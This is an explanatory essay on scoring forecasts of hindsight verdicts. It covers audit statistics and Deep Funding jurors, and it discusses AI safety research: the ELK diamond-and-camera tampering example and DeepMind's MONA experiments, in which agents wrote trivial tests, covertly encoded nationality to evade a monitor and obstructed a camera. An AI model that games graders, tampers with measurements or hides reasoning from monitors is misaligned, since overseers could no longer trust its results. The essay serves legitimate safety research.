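An AI could be the judge instead of historians. A commenter on Gooen's February 2025 post about AI intellectuals suggests having a person or an AI system recommend a strategy now. In ten years, the most trusted AI evaluator available would score it. Forecasting systems would predict that score today. Alternatively, everyone could agree to delay the scoring until an AI is good enough to do it.

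Using AI models as the historians could make evaluations cheap enough for the judge to assess far more than 1 per cent of the works. But running the same model several times would not replace Hanson's independent groups, because the copies would make the same mistakes. Hanson has said that AIs should be allowed to compete for the historians' role if they have to meet the same standards as people.

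In ten years, people may also disagree about which AI is the most trusted. Forecasters would have to predict which AI people settle on, and what values its developers gave it, before they could say anything about the strategy.

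## What happens when a system is rewarded for a good predicted verdict

In most of the cases so far, people read a forecast and then decide what to do. A city that learns its flood plan has a 0.7 chance of approval in ten years can weigh that number against the plan's cost and its own doubts. But the city could also use the forecast as a target, either by asking an AI planner for thousands of plans and adopting the one with the highest forecast, or by training the planner to write plans with high forecasts.

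Arun expects forecasts from his recursive chain to become much less reliable when developers use them as a target. The same problem applies to other forecasts of verdicts. Searching for plans with high forecasts tends to turn up plans the forecaster overrates. A plan can also get a better verdict without doing any more good.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the forecast for each is its true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single forecast is biased, but the plan with the highest forecast is the one with the highest error. Whoever picks that plan will overrate it by about 2.5 on average. The figure is 1.5 for ten plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

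Choosing by forecast still helps if some plans really are better. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 forecasts is about 3.5 above the average. On average, half of that is real and half is error, so the city gets a plan about 1.8 better than average, but will be disappointed if it was counting on 3.5.

Forecasters can correct for this by moving every forecast towards the average. If V is the variance of the plans' true values and E is the variance of the errors, they should multiply each forecast's distance from the average by V/(V + E), which is half in this example. The correction matters most when the forecaster understands some plans better than others. With V = 1, a forecast of 3 above the average with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5 above, while a forecast of 4 above with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8 above. The city should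 then choose the plan with the lower original forecast.

But this works only if the forecasters' estimates of their own errors are accurate for the plans the search will produce. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has an unusual design that leads the forecaster to predict approval with probability 0.99, when the true chance is 0.1. This mistake hardly affects calibration on plans that people write. But a planner that generates 100,000 plans will produce about ten with this design, and they will probably receive the highest forecasts. Training on the forecasts can have the same effect, even if no one compares a list of plans, because it makes the planner more likely to produce designs with high forecasts. Real verdicts would eventually reveal the mistake, but that might take ten years.

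### Plans that win approval without doing good

A perfect forecaster would solve the selection problem but could make a planner more likely to choose plans whose failures are hidden. For example, an honest plan might have a 0.6 chance of doing good and the same chance of approval, while another has only a 0.1 chance of doing good but a 0.9 chance of approval because its failures would be well hidden. A perfect forecaster would forecast approval at 0.6 and 0.9, so a planner rewarded for high forecasts would prefer the second plan. A weaker forecaster that didn't foresee the concealment might have given that plan only 0.1.

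A system rewarded for a good predicted verdict may engage in measurement tampering, which means making an outcome look good to those who measure it without making it good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted judgment. If some actions would make the camera show a safe diamond after the diamond is gone, the system may choose them even though all its predictions are correct.

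More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues worry that sufficiently complex plans would still defeat them, and that people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather have the predicting model answer questions about what is really happening, since it could hardly predict the video correctly without some internal information about the tampering. Developers could train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it still answers truthfully on harder ones.

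Two different reporters would do well in this training. One would translate the model's information about the vault into human terms, and the other would predict what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, but the second fits the training data better where it contains human mistakes. The second reporter in effect forecasts the verdict, so it can't reveal what the judges have missed. Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the first reporter, but find a possible failure in each. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

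The forecaster itself can also exploit a weak measure. In an example from Arun, developers ask an AI which method of auditing AI systems will work best. They measure each method's success by how well it catches misbehaviour they deliberately trained into test models. The AI gets the most reward by naming a method that will do well on the test models, even if it would miss real misbehaviour.

A planner might also change what the judges value. Suppose a flood plan includes ten years of cheerful publicity about the river wall. The panel could receive accurate damage figures and still approve of the plan because its members have grown fond of the wall. The city could try to prevent this by choosing judges from elsewhere who haven't seen the publicity. But these judges would know less about the city and might care about different things, and some of their evidence would come from residents who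 had seen the publicity.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A forecast can affect the verdict even if nobody intends it to. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecasting system whether their competitors will stick to cautious release schedules for the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that holding back alone would achieve nothing, so it speeds up too. The forecast comes true mainly because the companies read it.

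A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a council will maintain its new river wall only if the forecast probability of approval is at least 0.5. The wall has a 0.8 chance of approval with maintenance and a 0.05 chance without it. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.05 would both be accurate, but their expected Brier penalties are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore forecast 0.05, which leads the council to neglect the wall.

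One remedy is to forecast the verdict the council would reach if nobody saw the forecast. The organisers could randomly withhold a few forecasts and score only those, much as Hanson's bets count only for works that historians evaluate. The forecaster then can't improve her score by influencing the council, because the council never reads the scored forecasts.

However, the council wants to know what will happen after it reads the forecast. Suppose it would maintain the wall with probability 0.5 if it saw no forecast. The right answer to the conditional question is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. If the council reads that number, it stops maintaining the wall because 0.425 is below its threshold, and the chance of approval falls to 0.05. The council would do better to ask for two forecasts, one for a maintained wall and one for a neglected wall. Withholding a forecast achieves little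 if the council can get a similar one from another copy of the same model.

Arun mentions two related proposals. A model could make its forecast for an imagined world without such forecasting systems, or developers could design it to ignore the effect of its predictions on other people. He acknowledges that both have problems and would need changes to work with recursive forecasting. The danger also grows if the AI acts between forecasts, since it could help make its own predictions come true. Developers could restrict it to forecasting, but that would make it much less useful.

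### Rewarding what an overseer expects

Developers could train a planner by waiting to see the consequences of its actions and rewarding it based on what they observe. This gives it credit for benefits that nobody foresaw, but it also reinforces any series of steps that ends in a good measurement, including steps that interfere with the measurement. They could instead reward each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be.

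Christiano proposed an early version of this in 2014, called an approval-directed agent. It estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent forecasts its overseer's judgment, though not a judgment made in hindsight. The overseer usually doesn't give the rating. If an action is brilliant for reasons she wouldn't understand even after long thought, the agent has no reason to take it.

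The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks that an expensive river wall is sure to hold, while a cheap one has a 99 per cent chance of holding and would be slightly better if it did. The agent expects the overseer to find out whether the cheap wall would hold before she rates the two options. If she gives the better option 1 and the other 0, the cheap wall has an expected rating of 0.99 and the expensive one only 0.01, so the agent builds the cheap wall. If she instead gives the expensive wall 0.9, and the cheap wall 1 if it would hold and −100 if it would collapse, the cheap wall's expected rating is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so the agent builds the expensive one.

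Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps and γ reduces their weight. MONA trains it to maximise

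rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards are absent from the formula. A step that would make a later measurement easier to win therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer already thinks it is a good step.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesirable strategy that needs at least two steps. It does not prevent reward hacking in a single step, so the agent can still gain by making the overseer too optimistic about the action she is evaluating. Liang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by showing evaluators simulated consequences.

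The two papers' advice seems opposite because they deal with different situations. The shopping chatbot couldn't alter the television, whereas an agent that acts over many steps may be able to change the outcome the evaluator sees. For future systems with superhuman abilities, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to reward expectations and use other methods against deception within a single step.

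### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let rewards from later steps influence training on earlier steps. The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

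In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. The researchers had another language model grade the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. If the problem was to count something in a list, the tests might use only an empty list, so a program that always returned zero would pass. This agent earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on better tests that the researchers had held back.

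Filan, who interviewed the paper's co-author David Lindner for a podcast, asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they were just as correct. Lindner thought the grader probably preferred thorough tests even though its instructions didn't mention them. The team hadn't tried a version that rewarded only correctness, so MONA's success here may have depended on the grader having good judgment beyond its instructions. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

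In the second task, the agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent given ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet made nearly perfect decisions. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, so it must have been encoding nationality in the wording of its summaries. The MONA agent was right about 70 per cent of the time, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

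The researchers say this shows that agents can learn to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But in one run they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed the information covertly. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The task is therefore good evidence that rewards from later steps can teach an agent to pass on hidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

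In the third task, the agent pushed a block into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, but an agent that obstructed the camera could score with a second block as well. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent behaved as intended, and with longer horizons it learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but the researchers could still find one that did not lead it to obstruct the camera.

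Another loan experiment based approval for the agent on an observed result instead of the overseer's expectation. The result was how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision after reading the agent's summary. Although the agent still learned from one step at a time, it learned to pass nationality on to the copy. A short horizon therefore wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking when approval depended on what happened next.

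### A prediction market as overseer

How much the agent can achieve depends on how well the overseer can judge its actions, and she might judge them better with help from expert forecasters. The paper describes six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she herself would finish the task after this step | The agent learns only plans that she could complete |
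| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent learns only steps whose value she can see |
| Relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from reward hacking |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality | The agent can nudge her into completing a plan she would reject |
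| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Observes the real result | The method becomes ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. Verdict forecasts from a market belong in the third row. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah include prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, provided the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens.

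A reader of the post objected that people often can't interpret a market. Perhaps no single person would understand the agent's strategy, or traders might correctly guess that its steps would lead to whatever counts as a good outcome without understanding how. Either would bring back much of the problem with rewarding real outcomes. According to the reply, it is indeed no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy when a market is used, and the paper discusses this.

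In the paper's loan task, suppose traders bet on whether the agent will make the right decision. The price should be about 0.70 if the summary has no trace of nationality and close to 1 if it secretly conveys nationality. If the overseer uses these prices as approval, she will reward the hidden message without noticing it.

In their interview, Filan and Lindner discuss when approval fails in this way. It can fail when the overseer predicts that a plan will earn a high reward but not that the agent will get it by bad means. There is no problem if she doesn't foresee the reward, since she then has no reason to approve the plan, or if she foresees both the reward and the bad means. Lindner thought this failure was unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. It seems quite likely with a good market, because a single well-informed trader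 can raise the price without telling anyone why.

The overseer could ask traders to forecast the verdict of judges who will receive a full account of how the result came about. This would help if someone could produce such an account. Otherwise, the traders would do best by predicting what poorly informed judges will say.

### Good plans that the overseer would reject

MONA also discourages plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn this move, because a human overseer couldn't have predicted how much it would help.

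Filan isn't convinced by this example. He told Lindner that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and that commentators found it unusual but seemed to partly understand it. He thinks some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because their merits may become clear only after about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a system that plays like a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and is fairly optimistic that such agents could become much better than their overseers, since he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

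In a comment on the blog post, another reader worried that the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves of a click on the wrong link, she will see that the agent is on the wrong page and can approve of going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, but a bad flood plan may look fine for years after the agent has moved on.

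In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except where a safety requirement was so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### The verdict of protected future humans

An overseer today may be unable to judge a plan's distant consequences, but people with more time to learn and think might do better. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could judge its actions by predicting what such people would conclude. The AI would have to keep those people safe while they worked out what they wanted.

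The proposal starts with someone alive today, who asks the AI about the possible futures it is considering. She looks only at the next 24 hours and chooses the person she would most like to decide for her. This will usually be herself a day later, in a future where she is unharmed and has had enough to eat, but she can choose someone wiser. That person then chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts all these choices, then selects its action according to how much the last delegate would like it.

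Christiano and colleagues think the AI only needs to understand that future people will want to be safe and to have the resources to carry out whatever they decide. They don't expect it to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail. It can work towards securing that safety and those resources, and leave the harder questions to future people. Small mistakes could accumulate as each delegate chooses the next, but the researchers point out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

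The proposal assumes the AI answers questions honestly, so it depends on solving the problem of the diamond and the camera. Even with honest answers, the main difficulty is manipulation that nobody can recognise. In the report's example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips. Five years later, she sincerely believes paperclips are wonderful. She is healthy and free, and she sees nothing wrong in her history. An AI that acts on her predicted verdict might do something similar, because it may be easier to make her enthusiastic about the result than to serve her well.

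Christiano and colleagues would therefore separate the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. Someone in one possible future would judge a different future by asking the AI about it, so manipulating the people in a future wouldn't improve that future's rating. They also suggest averaging the verdicts from futures that look equally good to the person today. Suppose she might see one of 100 advertisements. If she sees the marketer's, she will later rate a world full of paperclips at 0.95, and if she sees one of the other 99, she will rate it at 0.10. The average is about 0.11, so the AI would not pursue the paperclips, even if nobody found out how the advertisement worked.

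Both remedies have acknowledged problems. The judge may have different preferences from everyone who lives in the future she is judging. The AI may be unable to calculate the average, because it would have to work out how people would have turned out in circumstances that never arose, including ones where anyone trying to manipulate them had made different choices.

The average can also be wrong when good judgment depends on unusual conditions. Suppose people can think clearly for years only in the kind of air they evolved to breathe. If the AI considers many other atmospheres, most of the people it imagines will slowly lose their minds, and their verdicts will outweigh the verdicts of those who still think clearly. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to futures that resemble the conditions humans are adapted to. The AI would then have to work out which changes to people's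 surroundings could impair their judgment.

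## What a checked sample shows about the forecasts that are never checked

Anyone who chooses plans by their predicted verdicts needs to know how accurate the predictions are, but real verdicts are usually available for only a few plans. Suppose a government has forecasts of the ten-year verdict on 1,000 local flood plans but can afford to evaluate only 50. It picks 50 plans at random, waits for panels to reach their verdicts, and scores the forecasts against them. It then has to use those scores to judge the other 950 forecasts.

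### Fifty audits of a thousand plans

Suppose the penalties on the 50 audited plans have an average Brier score of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average is 0.2/√50, or 0.028, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, 0.055. The average for all 1,000 forecasts is therefore probably between 0.105 and 0.215. That whole range is better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. But if 70 per cent of the plans win approval, a constant forecast of 0.7 would score 0.21, which is within that range, so the audit leaves some doubt about whether the forecasters can tell good plans from bad ones.

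The margin depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of plans. Fifty random audits of a million plans would give almost the same margin of 0.055. To halve the margin for the 1,000 plans, the government would need about 175 audits.

Rare disasters are also hard to detect from an average. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans have a hidden flaw, the forecasters gave each of them a 0.95 chance of approval, and the panels would condemn all ten. Each forecast has a penalty of about 0.90, but together the ten add only 0.009 to the average. The chance that the audit includes none of them is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60 per cent.

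Even if the audit finds no disasters, there could still be many. If a share r of the plans contain one, the probability that 50 audits miss them all is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until r reaches about 0.06. The government could therefore find nothing and still have nearly 60 such plans. It would need to audit about 260 plans for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten.

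Auditing high-stakes plans more often can work better. Suppose 100 of the plans involve large dams or barriers, and all ten disasters are among them. The table compares a simple random draw with one that takes half its audits from these 100 plans.

| | 50 from all 1,000 plans | 25 from the 100 large plans, 25 from the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given large plan is audited | 5% | 25% |
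| Chance that a given smaller plan is audited | 5% | 2.8% |
| Chance of missing all ten disasters | 60% | 5% |
| Margin of error for the overall average | 0.055 | 0.07 |

The government estimates the average a little less precisely and becomes much more likely to discover the disasters. But if it has guessed wrong and all ten disasters are among the smaller plans, the second design misses them 75 per cent of the time.

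The second design also needs reweighting. If penalties average 0.30 on large plans and 0.15 on smaller ones, the plain average of the 50 audited penalties is 0.225, which makes the forecasts look worse than they are. Each audited large plan represents four plans and each audited smaller one represents 36, so the correct estimate is (4 × 25 × 0.30 + 36 × 25 × 0.15)/1,000 = 0.165. In general, the government should divide each audited plan's penalty by its chance of being audited, add up the results and divide by the total number of plans. Every plan needs a known chance of an audit, greater than zero. That chance should depend on something like the plan's cost and not on its forecast, since forecasters could otherwise gain by misreporting.

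If the audited plans are drawn at random, they differ from the others only by chance, even in ways that nobody thought to record. But the government has to finish auditing the plans it draws. If 40 of the 50 audits reach a verdict, with an average penalty of 0.15, and the other ten never do, the average for all 50 could be anywhere from 0.12, if the ten missing forecasts were perfect, to 0.32, if they were as bad as possible.

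### When forecasts resolve by themselves

Many organisations just score whatever has resolved so far. This gives them more data, but quick and cheap cases are over-represented.

Suppose half of the 1,000 plans are small and half are large, with average penalties of 0.12 and 0.30. After three years, 400 small plans and 20 large ones have verdicts. The average penalty for these 420 is 0.129, with an apparent margin of error of 0.02, but the true average for all 1,000 is 0.21. Auditing 50 plans chosen at random would give a wider margin of error, but the expected average would be 0.21.

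The government could correct this error because it knows how large each plan is. It can't do the same when the chance of getting a verdict depends on what the verdict would be. Suppose half of all plans deserve approval, and cities publish 80 per cent of the favourable evaluations but 20 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Approvals will then make up 80 per cent of the published verdicts. Judged on those verdicts, a forecaster who said 0.5 for every plan will look far too pessimistic, despite being right about the whole group, and one who said 0.8 will look perfectly calibrated.

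Questions with deadlines have a similar problem. "Will the river wall fail by 2036?" can resolve as yes in any year, but as no only at the end. If 10 per cent of 1,000 walls will fail, at an even rate over ten years, about 40 questions will have resolved after four years, all as yes. An accurate forecast of 0.1 will have a penalty of 0.81 on each.

When DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed research forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, they had results for only 66 of the 100 projects. Some of the other 34 may have needed more time, but researchers may also be slower to report a treatment that did nothing. In that case, the forecasters' tendency to overestimate effects would be stronger across all 100 projects than among the 66.

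Suppose forecasters expected an average effect of 0.25, and the 66 known effects averaged 0.15. The forecasts would be 0.10 too high. If the other 34 effects averaged 0.05, the overall average would be 0.116, and the forecasts would be 0.134 too high.

Some of the platform's findings help with judging forecasts that have no result. Forecasters who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, so a good record on resolved questions is a reason to trust a forecaster on unresolved ones. Her confidence is a poor guide, because more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt asked people to forecast the results of this analysis. That question was much more likely than most to be answered, because they were doing the research themselves.

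Some projects that re-examine published research use random samples, and others don't. Brodeur (2026) covers 110 studies in economics and political science, from 12 journals that require authors to share their data and code. The researchers state that their sample isn't random or representative. Journals without such a rule could have more errors, and this sample can't show how many. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* used a stratified random sample of 100 studies, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. The random draw makes it easier to extend that figure to similar studies outside the sample. The figure also suggests that the result of an audit by a single evaluator may depend a lot on who the evaluator is. A random sample can become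 less representative later, as happened in SCORE when replicators completed far more work in some fields than in others.

### From one-month verdicts to ten-year verdicts

For the first ten years, a government with ten-year plans can score only shorter-term forecasts. Selecting plans at random doesn't help, because none has a ten-year verdict yet.

Suppose half of the plans are sound and will keep the public's approval. The others are fragile, with a 2 per cent chance each month of permanently losing it. One forecaster knows which plans are fragile, while another knows only the average risk and gives every plan the same probability. The table shows the two forecasters' expected Brier penalties.

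| Time until the verdict | Knows which plans are fragile | Gives every plan the same probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| 1 year | 0.084 | 0.096 |
| 3 years | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| 10 years | 0.040 | 0.248 |

Both forecasters have nearly perfect records after one month, because almost nothing has happened yet. The government would need about 1,600 one-month verdicts for the expected difference between their penalties to reach twice its standard error. After ten years, a handful of verdicts would be enough. By then, the second forecaster's penalty is almost as high as if she had answered 0.5 to everything.

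In this example the same process operates throughout the ten years, but in practice different things may matter at different times. A panel that meets after a month will probably react to the plan's cost and to how well the council explained it. After ten years, maintenance and the weather may matter more, and the panel may have new members who care about different things. A forecaster could therefore predict the first panel's conclusions very well and still be unable to predict the later panel's.

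Plans from the same period are also affected by the same chance events. A decade with few storms could make hundreds of careless plans look good. Fifty random audits would still give the right margin of error for the forecasts on those 1,000 plans, but they would be less useful for estimating how well the same forecasters would do in another decade. If any two penalties from the same decade have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error for that second estimate is about 0.135 with 50 audits, and still 0.125 if the government audits all 1,000 plans. The extra audits reduce it so little because they all come from a single decade.

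Scoring forecasts after one month, one year and three years would at least show whether accuracy changes with time. The government would still have to assume that the pattern continues up to ten years. AI systems have matched expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and anyone who relies on them for ten-year verdicts on that basis must make the same assumption.

### Deep Funding and its jurors

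A random sample of real verdicts can still mislead if the verdicts measure the wrong thing. Deep Funding is a scheme for dividing money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum, a blockchain network, depends on. According to *Deep Funding*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, jurors rate a few of the projects, and the models that best match those ratings set the weights for the whole network of projects.

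*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a later round with $350,000 for 98 main projects and their dependencies (the software they use), about 3,000 projects in all. The round used a prediction market to set the weights and a separate modelling contest to find good traders. A main project with a weight of 0.1 receives $35,000. If its originality score is 0.8, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies.

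Allan Niemerg, who built the app for the later round, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the trial collected about 650 comparisons from a small jury of 45 people over nine months. In each comparison, a juror said which of two projects was more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more valuable it was. In the later round, about 50 people logged in and roughly 20 finished. Niemerg thinks the main obstacle was that busy experts had little reason to take part.

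The jurors often disagreed. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* (Gasquez), one of the contest's entrants analysed 407 of the trial comparisons, made by 37 jurors. Most pairs (78.5 per cent) had only one juror. When two or more jurors judged the same pair, they all agreed 58 per cent of the time. Two jurors tossing coins would agree half the time, and three a quarter of the time.

Individual jurors never contradicted themselves about the order of projects, but they did about the size of the differences. A juror might rate A three times as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, which makes A six times as valuable as C, but then rate A only twice as valuable as C. The typical juror also exaggerated the differences. Niemerg found that the median stated ratio was 5 to 1, but the weights that best fit all the comparisons together implied a median of only 1.8 to 1.

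With so few comparisons, one juror could have a large effect on the weights. Gasquez removed each juror in turn and recalculated the weights. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed them by an average of 33.5 per cent. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than 5.5 per cent.

Disagreement among jurors also limits how well any model can predict a juror's choice. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that jurors disagree about which project should rank higher 40 per cent of the time. If each juror sides with the prevailing view with probability a, two jurors agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.6 when a is about 0.72. Even a model that always predicted the prevailing view would therefore match a single juror only about 72 per cent of the time. A model that did better on a small public sample would probably have learned the quirks of particular jurors.

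### Starting from the answer

In the later round, maintainers of the main projects used the app to divide credit among their dependencies. An earlier version had relied on comparisons between pairs, but the lists were full of irrelevant tools, and the attempt largely failed. Niemerg therefore had an AI system estimate the weights by examining how each project used its dependencies. Maintainers saw these estimates in a table and changed the ones they disagreed with. They might correct four to seven entries in a list of 70.

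This saved a lot of work, but it also gave contest entrants an easy way to predict the answers. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (Anas), an entrant reasoned that most jurors would change only a few values, and so treated the pre-filled weights as the "strongest prior". On the three projects with public jury data, these weights alone had a loss of 1.037. Blending in other public information reduced the loss to 0.910.

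The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of credit, so it counts misplaced credit twice, once where a share is too high and once where another is too low. If 1.037 is the total for the three projects, the pre-filled weights misplaced 1.037/(3 × 2), or 17 per cent, of an average project's credit, and the other 83 per cent was already where the maintainers ended up putting it. Another entry, posted alongside Anas's, used a statistical model with 45 features of the software and its history. One of them, a dependency's rank in the pre-filled weights, accounted for 60 per cent of their total importance.

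The AI may have been right. Several maintainers told Niemerg that it had identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. But people who start from a number often stay too close to it, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. The organisers could test this by giving randomly chosen maintainers different starting weights. If their final answers also stay close to those weights, the contest is partly measuring what the app displayed.

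The market could have the same problem, because the organisers also used these AI weights as its opening prices. If no trader changed a price and no maintainer changed a weight, the market would appear to have predicted the jury perfectly even though nobody had judged anything. At the time of *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders had bet only about $1,500.

The app also showed a suggested answer next to each pair of main projects, based on weights that Gasquez had produced. Niemerg told the language model that wrote the suggestions to disagree with those weights less than 10 per cent of the time. Later jurors therefore read advice based on a contest entrant's forecasts before they gave their verdicts.

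### Scoring well without valuing anything better

Some entrants improved their scores by studying the scores. The public leaderboard for dividing credit among dependencies covered only three of 83 projects and 162 of the 3,677 shares that entrants had to estimate. One entrant, Anas, changed the weights for projects outside those three and found that the score didn't change.

In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Omniacs.DAO let AI systems propose small changes to a set of weights and kept those that improved the score. For the 98 main projects, giving zero weight to about 29 of them improved the score most, cutting the loss from 0.3626 to 0.3275. Omniacs.DAO concluded that the jury disliked spreading money over unimportant projects. But the public sample may have had few ratings of those projects, in which case any weight given to them could only hurt the score.

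For originality, the group got a top score for a while by submitting 0.76 for every project, which did not distinguish one project from another. These were public scores, and the organisers had kept back other judgments for the final ranking. Holding back judgments protects against entrants who fit the public sample too closely, but not against a habit that the remaining jurors share.

There are also signs that the jurors' ratings reflected more than personal quirks. Gasquez had nine language models compare the projects in the trial without using any of the jurors' answers, and the resulting weights led the public leaderboard for most of that contest. The models and the jurors may have recognised the same useful software, or the projects' fame may have influenced both. For the later round, an entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* compared the jury's weights with a measure of how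 central each project is in the network of dependencies. The correlation was −0.13, which, with at most 98 projects, is too close to zero to show that jurors marked down widely used software, but there is no sign that they favoured it.

The choice of what to rate wasn't fully random either. Jurors in the later round picked the three projects they considered most valuable, then received seven random ones, which they could swap for others. This resembles auditing high-stakes items more often, but nobody knew each project's chance of selection, so the organisers couldn't reweight the ratings exactly. A committee of three then counted only judgments with strong written reasons. Members could easily find reasons more convincing when they already agreed with the conclusion.

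Even a large, consistent jury would not have given a hindsight verdict, because the jurors were asked how valuable the projects were to Ethereum at the time. One maintainer raised the weight of a dependency because of planned protocol work, but that was his own forecast. To get a hindsight verdict, the organisers could ask a new jury in 2031 which projects had turned out to matter most since 2026. *Deep Funding*, a set of notes by a participant, observes that nobody checks the weights once they are set, and calls for claims about the scheme that evidence could prove wrong. One such claim would be that the weights will match the 2031 jury's verdict.

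### Checks that need no verdict

Some forecasts never resolve, so a random audit can't compare them with a verdict. An auditor can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. In the earlier flood example, the chance of a flood was 0.1, and the chance of approval was 0.25 if there was a flood and 0.75 if there wasn't. Together, these imply a 0.70 overall chance of approval. If the forecaster says 0.85 instead, at least one of her four numbers must be wrong.

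One way to measure such a contradiction is by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives approval a probability of 0.7 and disapproval 0.4, and is willing to trade bets that pay $1 if correct at those prices. A trader can sell her both bets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the panel decides, for a profit of $0.10.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied checks like these to a range of AI forecasters and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. Some of the checks correlated strongly with accuracy, which makes them useful for spotting a careless forecaster before any verdict arrives. However, the correlation is across forecasters, so it doesn't show which of one forecaster's answers are wrong. The comparison also used only questions that had already resolved, and the same relationship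 may not hold for verdicts ten years away.

Consistent forecasts can be badly wrong. If the forecaster puts the chance of a flood too low, at 0.01, her forecast of approval becomes 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.745, and her answers are still consistent. Developers who reward a model for consistency could also make consistency a weaker sign of accuracy, since a simple program can adjust contradictory numbers until they agree without any new information about floods.

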